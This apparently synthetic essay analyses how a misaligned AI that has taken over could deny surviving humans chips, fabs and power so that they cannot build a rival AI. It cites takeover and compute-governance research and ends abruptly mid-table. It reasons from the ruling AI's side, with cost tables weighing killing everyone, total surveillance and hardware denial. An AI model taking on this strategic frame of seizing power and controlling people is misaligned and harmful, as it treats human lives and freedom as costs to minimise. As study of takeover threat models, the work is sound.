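# Denying people chips and computing power as an alternative to wider restrictions under a ruling AI

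## An AI in control, the people it spares, and the rival they could build

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers have asked how such a system could take power from people and whether anyone would survive. Another question is what survivors would be allowed to do under an AI that nobody could overrule. The AI might control them tightly, since a species that built one powerful AI could build another. Hardware denial is a looser alternative, in which the AI would deny people the computing hardware a second AI would need but leave them free to speak, meet and travel.

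*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems working against their developers, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs that no human group controls seizing "effectively all power" by means other than bargains with people that they go on to honour. The author guesses that literal human extinction would follow in around 25% of such cases, and that about half of all people would die on average. The author also calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and one commenter, who doubts that an AI would care about people even a little, gives very different odds. The exact figures matter little here. Keeping people alive would take so small a part of a ruling AI's resources that a faint motive might be enough, so survival under AI rule is worth considering.

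A custodian AI is a ruling AI that holds effectively all power and keeps humans alive, though not necessarily out of kindness. A rival AI is a human-built AI that could threaten the custodian AI's control or goals. People disagree about whether humans under a custodian AI could ever pose a real threat, but denying them hardware only makes sense if they could. Assuming a single custodian AI is a simplification. Redwood Research's definition allows for several AIs in power at once, in which case people might get from one what another withholds.

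### The machines a rival AI would need

Building an AI takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain how these fit together in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute is the capacity to do arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a computing job in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any AI whose training took more than 10^26 operations and any cluster of machines capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running nonstop at 10^20 FLOP/s would take a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to complete 10^26 operations.

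An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer works through vast amounts of data and changes the weights until the model performs well. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing an output from an input. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips to run, although serving millions of users takes more compute in total than training does. The weights are a file that is easy to copy, so people who already had a capable model's weights could skip training.

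AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations side by side. The term usually means the high-end versions for data centres. They descend from graphics processors, which were first designed to draw images on screens. A fab is a factory that makes chips, and very few fabs can make the advanced ones. A data centre is a building that houses the chips, their cooling and power supply, and the networking that lets thousands of them act as one machine. Amazon's cloud business announced one system shortly before 2024 with 20,000 top-end chips, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that those chips alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. Such a data centre can cover several football fields.

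Compute is the only one of the four inputs that a ruler can withhold by keeping hold of a physical object. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. A chip can do only one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Skilled people are even harder to control decently than algorithms. Sastry and colleagues write that the governance of talent is "rightly limited by civil liberties", such as privacy and freedom of association and thought. No law would limit a custodian AI in that way, but people would lose roughly these freedoms if it went after researchers and ideas, because it would have to police what they read, what they said and whom they met. Denying hardware is appealing because the AI could control chips without directly restricting those freedoms.

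Sastry and colleagues write for human policymakers who want to steer AI development and keep its benefits. A custodian AI would use the same physical facts about computing hardware for a harsher purpose, to stop people from building a rival. Their evidence about what is feasible therefore applies to this case better than their policy advice does.

### Four levels of denial

Hardware denial means preventing people from making, owning or powering the machines that a rival AI would need. It can be narrow or broad, and each level below includes the ones before it.

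1. Large data centres. People may own chips, but they may not gather and power them by the thousand.
2. All advanced AI chips, and the fabs that can make them. Ordinary computers, phones and games consoles remain.
3. Consumer devices able to train or run sizeable models. Gaming computers go first, and ordinary laptops and phones follow as they grow more powerful.
4. All programmable electronics, down to the small controllers inside cars, lifts and pacemakers.

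The United States has already tried a partial version of level 2 against one country. Its export controls of October 2022, which it tightened a year later, barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced equipment and software for making them. The controls left out consumer chips, such as those for gaming. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend regulating industrial-scale AI compute and exempting everything small. They acknowledge that many capabilities, including risky ones, will come within reach of the exempt machines over time, because consumer chips keep getting faster and better methods (algorithmic progress) keep lowering the compute needed for a given AI capability.

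A government trying to slow a competitor can tolerate that leak, because a delay of some years is still useful. A custodian AI may not be able to, if a single rival AI would be enough to unseat it. Each fall in the compute needed to build such a rival would then give the custodian a reason to extend its restrictions from data-centre chips to people's home computers.

### Two ways for a restriction to be narrow

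Hardware denial sounds like a narrow restriction, but "narrow" can mean two things. A restriction is narrow in what it forbids if it rules out few kinds of action, and narrow in the monitoring it requires if the authorities can enforce it without observing most people. Three simple cases show that a restriction can be narrow in one sense without being narrow in the other.

A ban on enriching uranium is narrow both in what it forbids and in whom its enforcement affects. Enrichment is the industrial process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, carried further, into material for a bomb. Hardly anybody wants to do it, so the ban takes almost nothing from ordinary life. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and national authorities enforce it by keeping accounts of mines, processed ore and enrichment plants, with serial numbers and remote monitoring. A schoolteacher or a baker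 may never meet one of these inspectors.

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. Ore is enriched to become fuel or weapons material, and chips are used in long, expensive training runs to produce a model, which may be harmless or dangerous. They also describe where the comparison fails, and two of the differences affect monitoring. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up, while a chip in a suitcase emits no radiation. And knowing how to design a bomb is of little use without the material, whereas someone with moderate skill and a copy of a model's weights is already past the hardest step. North Korea also evaded nuclear controls, building up its capacity partly through illegal networks.

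Suppose a law forbids people to say one particular sentence and nothing else. The law is about as narrow as a law can be in what it forbids, but preventing the act would require watching everyone. Anyone can say the sentence anywhere, at any time, without equipment, so an authority set on preventing it would have to listen to every conversation and read every letter.

A curfew, by contrast, forbids an enormous range of innocent actions, from visiting a friend to walking home from a late shift, whatever their purpose. But a few patrols can enforce it, because they need to watch only the streets, and only at night. They don't need to know why someone is outside or what anyone says indoors, so most people, who stay at home, are not observed.

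All three verdicts depend on how many breaches the enforcer will tolerate. A government could police the forbidden sentence by waiting for complaints and punishing the offenders it heard about, which would take little listening but let most utterances pass. A curfew that had to catch every person outdoors would need cameras on every door. Regulators generally prefer to penalise harm after it has happened, and Sastry and colleagues reserve prevention for harms so large that no offender could make up for them. From a custodian AI's point of view, the completion of a rival AI is such a harm, because a penalty would be of little use to the custodian after it had lost control.

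Hardware denial at level 1 looks much like the uranium case, since the hardware it forbids is huge and rare and uses a lot of electricity. The resemblance is much weaker at level 3, where the forbidden hardware may be small enough to keep in a bedroom or a coat pocket.

### Neighbouring ideas in *Life 3.0*

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a physicist's survey of where AI might lead, outlines twelve long-run outcomes of the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more able than people. Four of them (Zookeeper, 1984, Reversion and Gatekeeper) help show where hardware denial fits among the possible outcomes.

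In Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people for much the same reason that people keep pandas, as a curiosity that takes almost no resources to keep. Tegmark lists no specific laws for this world. In one version, the AI confines people to a "happiness factory" of virtual reality and recreational drugs and uses the rest of the Earth for other things. It in effect forbids them to leave, and enforces this itself. The custodian AI is in much the same position as the zookeeper, but by denying people hardware it could hold that position without confining them.

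In Tegmark's 1984 scenario, humans run a worldwide surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research and deletes the idea of superintelligence from the historical record. The state can log every call, email, web search and card payment. It has no single dictator, and the bureaucracy keeps going because people use the surveillance technology to hold one another in check. Tegmark thinks that only a global totalitarian state could make the whole world give up a technology, because any nation that kept it would grow rich and strong enough to overrun the others. Under a custodian AI, no nation is competing for the top position, so this argument doesn't apply. His conclusion might still hold for a different reason, which is that whoever enforces a ban on research has to find out who is doing it.

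Reversion removes the technology itself. Prometheus, the AI in the story that opens the book, releases an engineered pandemic that leaves about 100 million people alive, none of whom know any science. Its robots then tear down cities, factories, power lines and paved roads, and the survivors farm with early medieval tools. Finally, the robots dismantle one another and Prometheus destroys itself. This includes level 4 and goes far beyond it. The restrictions are as broad as possible, but they need no surveillance or enforcement after the demolition because nothing remains to ban. During the demolition, though, the robots thwart every attempt to document the lost technology, so even here removing objects involves controlling what people may write down. Tegmark expects the arrangement to last somewhat more than a thousand years.

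The Gatekeeper scenario comes closest to hardware denial. People deliberately build a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as necessary. It is indifferent to everything else, and would let humanity cause great suffering or die out. The Gatekeeper looks for forbidden projects with the least intrusive surveillance it can devise. It first tries to prevent them by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers carry on, it discourages them, then distracts them, and as a last resort sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their memories as well as their computers. A fifth scenario, Benevolent Dictator, has the same ban but much harsher enforcement. Everyone has a bracelet or implant through which the ruling AI can watch, sedate or kill them.

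The Gatekeeper acts mainly on people and what they know. Hardware is plentiful in its world, and robots only slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere. With so much computing power available, people may need only a few good ideas to build a superintelligence, and an AI that must stop those ideas has to watch anyone who might have them. A custodian AI that took away the hardware could perhaps watch fewer people, and people would own far fewer machines.

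Although the Gatekeeper interferes little, Tegmark's summary of the scenario says that technological progress is "forever stymied". Conn (2017) repeats the phrase in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a short guide to the twelve outcomes for the Future of Life Institute. In the chapter, Tegmark attributes the complaint to the Gatekeeper's critics, who give the example that people might never get out of the Solar System if spreading life through the cosmos takes the help of a superintelligence. The Gatekeeper blocks superintelligence and whatever only a superintelligence could invent. Hardware denial would block progress sooner, wherever a discovery depends on a machine that people may not own.

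## Whether an AI in control needs to restrict people at all

A custodian AI would need neither hardware denial nor a Gatekeeper's surveillance if it could safely let people build whatever they liked. The case for restricting them rests on three premises:

- People left to themselves could build a rival AI.
- A rival AI would cost the custodian a great deal.
- Preventing one costs the custodian less than running the risk.

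Researchers have argued over all three premises, mostly in comment threads on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI takeover. Even if they hold, the premises show only that the custodian has a reason to do something about people, and killing everyone would meet that need as well as denying people chips would.

### Whether people could build a rival that matters

The best evidence that people could build a second superintelligence is that they would already have built one. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares grants that people on their own might stand no chance against a superintelligent AI, but he sees the next superintelligence they build as a danger to it. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

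A second attempt to build superintelligence would start from a worse position than the first. The takeover might have wrecked data centres and killed many of the engineers. But the survivors would still know that superintelligence is possible, and they could learn a lot about the method from old papers.

Estimates of the remaining work differ enormously. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a future kind of AI unlike today's language models, estimates that it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get this AI from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. Ten people could complete even the upper figure in three years. The essay calls this belief unusual and contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which the same step takes millions of person-years. The difference matters to a custodian because ten people working in one house would be much harder to notice than an industry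 doing millions of person-years of research.

A new superintelligence would be a rival only if it could threaten an AI that had a head start and owned nearly all the computing power in existence. Ajeya Cotra and Ben Pace debated this in the comments on Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay on how ordinary training methods could produce an AI that takes over. Cotra thought it plausible that the AI would leave Earth alone after taking over, because it would give up so little by doing so. Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, objected that people might build a second AI that threatened the first, and guessed that the first would want to neutralise their computing capacity. Cotra replied that it could do so without killing anyone, then added that it might not need to, because an AI with far more compute than people could ever assemble on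 Earth could let them build computers and easily defeat whatever they trained.

Pace was confident that a billion soldiers would find a hundred barely a nuisance, but he wasn't sure that an AI with a trillion times the compute of a smaller AI could ignore it as safely. His doubt is reasonable. Soldiers are roughly equal in strength, so the larger army usually wins, whereas a small program can sometimes take over a very large computer system through one software flaw. In Cotra's favour, the custodian could use its trillionfold advantage in compute to look for its own flaws first. Neither could point to a past fight between AIs of such different sizes.

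Nine days later, Pace added that he thought the weaker AI was unlikely to be an existential threat. His argument required only that dealing with it would take notably more resources than killing everyone, and he couldn't estimate how many it would take.

### What it would cost to keep people alive and harmless

Soares compares three ways for the AI to protect itself. It could kill people and use their bodies for parts, build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they might create, or monitor them closely enough to detect and shut down every attempt. He thinks killing is the easiest, because people are clever and would try to subvert the monitoring. This supplements his main argument that an AI with no concern for people would consume the energy and matter they depend on, even if they posed no threat. He does not discuss taking away people's hardware.

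Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied to Soares's post with a guess that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Almost all of that gain would come from saving time. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, and Christiano guessed that keeping Earth liveable would delay the expansion by something closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose resources by waiting because the universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach. But the universe is already about 165 billion months old, so one more month makes very little difference. On views like MIRI's, which Christiano finds implausible, the delay would be only hours or days, so the AI would lose even less by sparing people.

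In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives similar estimates. He expects keeping physical humans alive would delay the AIs' expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth as well would raise the loss, though probably still to less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might use about a trillionth.

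Those differences in the resources needed to keep people alive matter because hardware denial can leave people free to travel only if the custodian has preserved somewhere to go. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, while a commenter on his notes puts it at no more than 10 to 15%. But an AI with only a small motive might choose the kind of survival that takes the fewest resources, and Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. In a shelter, the custodian would control every door as well as every machine.

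An AI might also fail to act on a weak motive. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of very small priorities that need very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would be slightly motivated to spare people but never get round to it. Working out a careful set of liberties for people is more complicated than sparing them, so it would be easier to neglect.

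Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, joined the exchange between Cotra and Pace to argue that keeping people from building a rival, like keeping them alive, would take few resources. He says ruling AIs could easily assign each person several small superintelligent police drones, which would watch continually, restrain any physical action and put controls into all computers and robots. People could otherwise live in great wealth, with advanced technology. A commenter under Soares's post makes the same case, and judges that several AI police per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of present-day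 humanity's resources at $100 a year.

These are all guesses, but a rough calculation of the power needed supports them. Human civilisation runs on about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off nearly 20 trillion times as much. A custodian that had captured most of the Sun's output could therefore give its police as much power as all of humanity now uses, using only about one part in 20 trillion of that output. If it still depended on Earth's power stations, it could not do this, because the police would need as much power as the entire human economy, and Soares's case for killing would be much harder to answer.

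Soares replied that his post covered only an AI indifferent to people, and that he did not want to settle there whether a real one might care slightly. He thought an outcome close to hardware denial was too generous to expect, and gave a low probability to humanity living on in the solar system, held forever at a low level of technology. A commenter answered that people would more likely get a small share of resources, and that the AI would need few resources to spare them both the confinement and the low technology.

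### Four policies compared

A custodian choosing between policies would add up what each one uses and what each one leaves at risk, and would prefer the lowest total:

total cost = C + p × L

C is the share of the custodian's resources that the policy uses, p is the chance that people build a successful rival anyway, and L is the share of its resources the custodian would then lose.

The table sets L to 1, meaning that a successful rival takes everything. It assumes that keeping people alive uses a billionth of the AI's resources, the top of Christiano's range, and that enforcement uses a trillionth. The one-in-a-billion chance under total surveillance also comes from Christiano, but he gave it as an upper limit on the chance of serious inconvenience, not defeat. Neither he nor the others estimate the chance under hardware denial or no restriction, so those two values are illustrative.

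| Policy | Resources used (billionths) | Chance of a successful rival | Total cost (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0, plus any value the custodian sets on people |
| Watch everyone | 1.001 | 1 in a billion | about 2 |
| Deny hardware | 1.001 | 1 in a million | about 1,001 |
| No restriction | 1 | 1 in a thousand | about 1,000,001 |

Killing people uses no resources afterward, so the custodian will prefer it unless it values people being alive. If the custodian can watch everyone, it will spare them as long as their survival is worth more to it than about two billionths of its resources. This is why Christiano says that even tiny preferences for or against people would outweigh whatever resources the AI gained by killing them. If hardware denial were the only alternative to killing, the custodian would have to value people's survival about 500 times as much to spare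 them.

The policies in the table that keep people alive differ almost entirely in p × L. Enforcement uses so few resources that the custodian should choose it whenever it lowers the expected loss by more than a trillionth of everything the custodian has. Cotra's suggestion that an AI needn't stop people building computers therefore holds only if an unrestricted humanity has less than about one chance in a trillion of winning. That could be true, and a custodian could perhaps gather evidence by staging contests against weaker AIs that it built. But a custodian could be confident of an easy victory and still be far less sure than that. Without strong evidence, a cautious custodian would restrict people because doing so takes so little.

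The threshold is less extreme if a rival could do only limited damage. If it could destroy a millionth of the custodian's resources before losing, enforcement that uses a trillionth of those resources is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than one in a million.

### Why a custodian might choose the narrower policy

If enforcement takes few resources, that weakens Soares's argument for killing people, but it also removes the most obvious argument for hardware denial, which is that it takes less effort than watching everyone. If surveillance uses a trillionth of the custodian's resources, hardware denial can save at most that trillionth. Hardware denial also leaves more to chance, because nobody is looking for a laboratory that the inspectors missed. With the values in the table, not watching people adds an expected loss of about a millionth of the custodian's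 resources, roughly a thousand times what it uses to keep them alive. The custodian could also combine the two policies, as Shulman's proposal does with drones overhead and controls inside computers.

So the custodian needs a positive reason to leave people unwatched. It might care about their freedom. Greenblatt guesses there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would be willing to give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep humans alive, and a motive that strong would outweigh the extra risk a thousand times over. But his estimate is about concern for survival, and an AI could care a great deal about people's survival while still confining them, as a zookeeper does with animals. Greenblatt also considers outsiders, such as aliens the AI meets later, who might offer it something in return for keeping people alive. They could also ask for people to be free, though that adds a second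 speculation to the first.

Self-interest is another possible reason for restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an acquisitive AI that gives no weight to human welfare and can either trade for what people own or steal it. Even if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a competitor, a patient AI takes only part of what they make, because taking everything would lead them to produce less for it to take later. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the output of the people he taxes. The worst outcome in Thompson's model occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave and the AI is also short-sighted.

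This gives a custodian a reason to keep people productive, but it favours surveillance over hardware denial, because people produce more with computers than without them. Surveillance reduces output only if people work worse when they know they are watched. The argument also holds only if human output is worth having. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart and rearrange their matter into something more useful to it, in which case it would have no economic reason to keep them.

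A third reason is that the custodian's own police could cause it trouble, since Shulman's police would be superintelligent and number in the billions. Pace assumed that an AI able to oversee Earth and keep people from building computers would be very difficult to make. Thompson cites a related argument by the economist Joshua Gans, who suggested in 2018 that an AI bent on acquiring resources might hold back because it could not control the AIs to which it delegated the work. In Thompson's own model, the AI is strong enough to control them. A custodian less sure of its subordinates may prefer to guard factories and power stations, which takes fewer and much simpler guards.

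Of the three reasons for a custodian to choose hardware denial in particular, distrust of its own police is the most promising, because it doesn't require the custodian to value human liberty. But it applies only to a custodian that hasn't learned to build reliable subordinates, and such a custodian would also have more to fear from people.

### How the risk grows with time

Any policy that leaves people alive has to keep working. Pace raised this with Shulman as an objection to the drones. He recalled an estimate that life could last 10^36 years in this universe, against about five billion if it ended with the Sun. In that time, he suggested, someone as gifted as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might work out the basics of AI in their head, share them, and find a hidden place or material to run the computation on. Hardware denial would bear on the last of these steps, because the idea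 would do no harm until somebody found a machine to run it.

Suppose the chance of a successful rival is one in a billion each year, independent of other years. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − 10^−9)^n, or about e^(−n/10^9). Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one rival is only about one in a million. Over a billion years it is 63%, and over five billion it is 1 − e^−5, or about 99%. To keep the risk over five billion years below 1%, the custodian would have to hold the yearly chance to about two in a trillion. It could stop the risk from accumulating only by killing everyone. Christiano doesn't say what period his one in a billion covers, and it matters a great deal whether he means a year or all of history.

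A rival would probably be less dangerous in year four billion than in year four, but the calculation treats the two as equally dangerous. A custodian that kept expanding would by then hold many star systems, while a new AI on Earth would start with at most one planet. L in the formula therefore shrinks as the custodian's lead grows. If L halves every century, the expected loss over all future time is only about 144 times the expected loss in the first year. With a yearly chance of one in a billion, the custodian would expect to lose about one part in seven million of what it has, even if people never stop trying.

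This reply works only if the lead keeps growing in ways that protect the custodian. Intelligence may have limits, and if the custodian reached them, a late rival might eventually match it in skill though not in numbers. Or some discovery might let the weak destroy the strong. Shulman's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached, so even having a million star systems would be little protection. There is no known way to cause a vacuum collapse, but if one were possible, the custodian would have to police physics experiments as well as computers.

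If the lead keeps growing, most of the danger falls in the early years, when people are also least likely to be spared. Greenblatt points out that an AI without total dominance might exterminate most people to improve its odds of keeping power. Christiano likewise thinks that weak AI systems might find it hard to be sure that humans weren't a threat without killing them. The ruling AI that would gain the most from denying people hardware is therefore also under the most pressure to do something worse. An AI secure enough to be generous would hardly need to restrict anyone.

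That leaves a middle stage, in which the custodian is strong enough to spare people but not strong enough to ignore what they build. Hardware denial makes the most sense in this stage, which could be short, perhaps lasting only until the custodian has moved most of its industry off the Earth. After that, it could lift the restrictions at little risk, though it might keep them anyway because they require so little from it.

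### Other threats from people

Hardware denial is also enough only if a rival AI is the one thing people could make that would threaten the custodian. If people could seriously harm it by other means, it would have to restrict more than their access to chips.

Nuclear weapons are a threat to a custodian that is not yet secure. Cotra notes that people could physically destroy the data centres such an AI runs on. Nuclear bombs would do this quickly, and one exploded high above the ground also sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids over a wide area. Taking away computers would not remove the danger, because warheads already exist and people designed the first ones without electronic computers, using hand calculation and punched-card machines. The custodian would also have to confiscate the warheads and the enriched material. Like the ban on enrichment, this would affect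 very few people and need little monitoring. Once the custodian had spread beyond Earth, nuclear weapons would mostly endanger people rather than the custodian.

An engineered disease can't infect a computer, but it could still hurt a custodian that relied on human workers to run its power stations and mines, or one that kept people alive because it valued them. A custodian that valued people might restrict biology to protect them. That ban would be harder to enforce than one on warheads, because dangerous work needs only a small laboratory, which looks much like a harmless one. Even level 4, which would take away automated laboratory machines along with all other programmable electronics, would leave people able to grow microbes in a flask. The custodian might do better to protect people with clean indoor air and rapidly produced vaccines than to search for everyone growing dangerous microbes.

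Sabotage needs no rare equipment. People can cut a cable with hand tools, so a custodian that tried to prevent every such act would have to watch everyone. With spare cables and power stations, it could tolerate most of them. Sabotage becomes serious when it helps people get a rival AI. Under hardware denial, the custodian would own nearly all the advanced chips left in the world. Saboteurs who seized some of them, or who altered a copy of the custodian running on them, could have a rival without making any chips. The custodian would therefore have to secure its own machines as carefully as it kept machines from people, although it could do much of that without observing anyone who stayed away from them.

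Enhanced human intelligence is the slowest of these threats. Pace mentions "super-babies", by which he presumably means children selected or edited for very high intelligence. Each generation would take about twenty years to grow up, and people can't quickly copy themselves, so they would be weak opponents for a superintelligence. But they might be very good researchers, and could find ways to build a rival AI with much less compute. To prevent that directly, the custodian would have to regulate who had children and how, which is far more intrusive than guarding a chip factory. Otherwise, it would have to take away more of people's computing power each time they found a more efficient method.

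## Cutting off supply: chip factories, finished chips and electricity

A custodian AI that chose hardware denial would have to keep people from making chips, take away the chips they already had, and cut the power to any it failed to find. Governments that wanted to limit AI would have to do much the same, so researchers have already studied how hard each task is.

### Four properties of compute

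Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate data, algorithms and talent on the same four properties, and only compute scores high on all of them.

Large data centres are hard to hide, because one can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. They concede that a builder could put one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, which is a problem for a government that permits some kinds of AI and forbids others. A custodian AI that banned large data centres altogether wouldn't need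 to know.

A thing is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. Chips are excludable because their owner can unplug them, which cuts off even people who rent time on them over a network. Hackers can steal time on a chip, but they lose it once the owner notices.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up each chip's operations per second, memory and speed of data exchange with neighbouring chips. They can then estimate how long a given set of chips would need for a given training run. A ruler could therefore set a limit of 16 chips per person and check it. A limit on talent would hardly be workable, because talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

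The chip supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few producers that whoever controls them controls everything downstream. This concentration makes chips easier to find, withhold and count, since an authority that supervises a handful of factories can record each chip as it leaves. But concentration is the least permanent of these properties, because more companies could start making chips, whereas a chip will always be a physical object that someone can lock away.

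### From quartz to the data centre

Chips begin as quartz. Smelters extract silicon from it, and other plants purify the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin discs called wafers. Quartz is one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics preprint that measures concentration along the supply chain. Nobody could deny people quartz, so denial has to begin at the plants that process it.

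*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names two major suppliers of wafers (Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO), three suppliers of high-purity gases (Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products) and several Japanese makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on wafers. These companies also supply the makers of ordinary chips, so closing them would affect far more than AI.

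A secret project would not need much of their output. One standard wafer, 30 centimetres across, fits about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Ten thousand of those chips would take fewer than 200 wafers if every chip worked, and perhaps several hundred in practice, which would fit in a van. A custodian that relied on cutting off materials would therefore have to find very small stockpiles.

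Lithography is the hardest stage to replace. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, chemicals etch the pattern into the surface, and the fab repeats the process for dozens of layers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest patterns, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

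People rebuilding in secret would need an EUV machine or another way to draw patterns nearly as fine. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think other equipment could produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently. China offers a partial test, because export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country. Its domestic supply chain still produces some notable AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

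Akimitsu compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the producers' percentage shares. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 (100 squared), the maximum, because one producer has 100% of the market. Dividing 10,000 by any score gives the number of equal-sized producers that would result in that score. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal producers.

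The next step in the supply chain is the chip factory, or fab. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a wider count and says that AI chip production requires fewer than 20 fabs. Even on that count, a custodian could station guards at every site. A hidden fab would need extremely clean rooms, steady supplies of electricity and very pure water, and people with practical experience of making the process work.

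An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. Three firms make essentially all of it, and this stage scores 4,174, making it as concentrated as a market with about 2.4 equal producers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base. One firm does close to 90% of this work, and the stage scores 8,100. Rebuilders might manage without either, because a processor with ordinary memory still works, as gaming cards show, though it spends more time waiting for data.

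Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but a design is a set of files, so anyone with a copy would lose little if Nvidia disappeared. Server makers assemble the finished chips into racks, and data-centre operators connect the racks. There is little concentration at this end of the supply chain. Cloud platforms have a concentration score of 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms, so the chain is narrowest in the middle.

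The index counts producers but doesn't measure how hard they are to replace. A village with one baker scores 10,000, but a villager with an oven could open a second bakery within weeks. Akimitsu argues that AI's supply stages are different because users have few or no ready substitutes for them. That is true for a company that wants the best chips next year, but less certain for people who would accept much worse chips and could wait fifty years.

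### The chips that already exist

Closing every chip factory would leave people with the chips already in use. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts these in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so Google's recent TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The database covers dedicated AI chips from five large designers but not gaming cards, which become relevant at level 3 of hardware denial.

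By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts annual growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If the stock kept growing at that rate, it passed 30 million by the middle of 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips equal about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

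Most of these chips are in places a custodian could easily find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72% of new AI compute between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%.

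China's total shows how uncertain such counts are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from adding up supply and 2.8 million from adding up demand. Their close agreement depends on an assumption in the demand estimate, which starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that the whole fleet runs at 20% of capacity. At 10% the estimate would be about 5.6 million, and at 30% about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk considers that range plausible.

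An error of that size might not change an export policy, but it would matter a lot to a custodian trying to collect every chip. If the custodian missed 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, people would still have 200,000, enough for 12,500 clusters of 16.

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed plan for collecting chips. Their proposed treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored building. The table shows when they expect the authorities to have registered clusters of each size. It also gives each cluster's approximate power use, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's total power use.

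| H100s in the cluster | Approximate power | Registered by | Does monitoring electricity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Day 1 | Yes |
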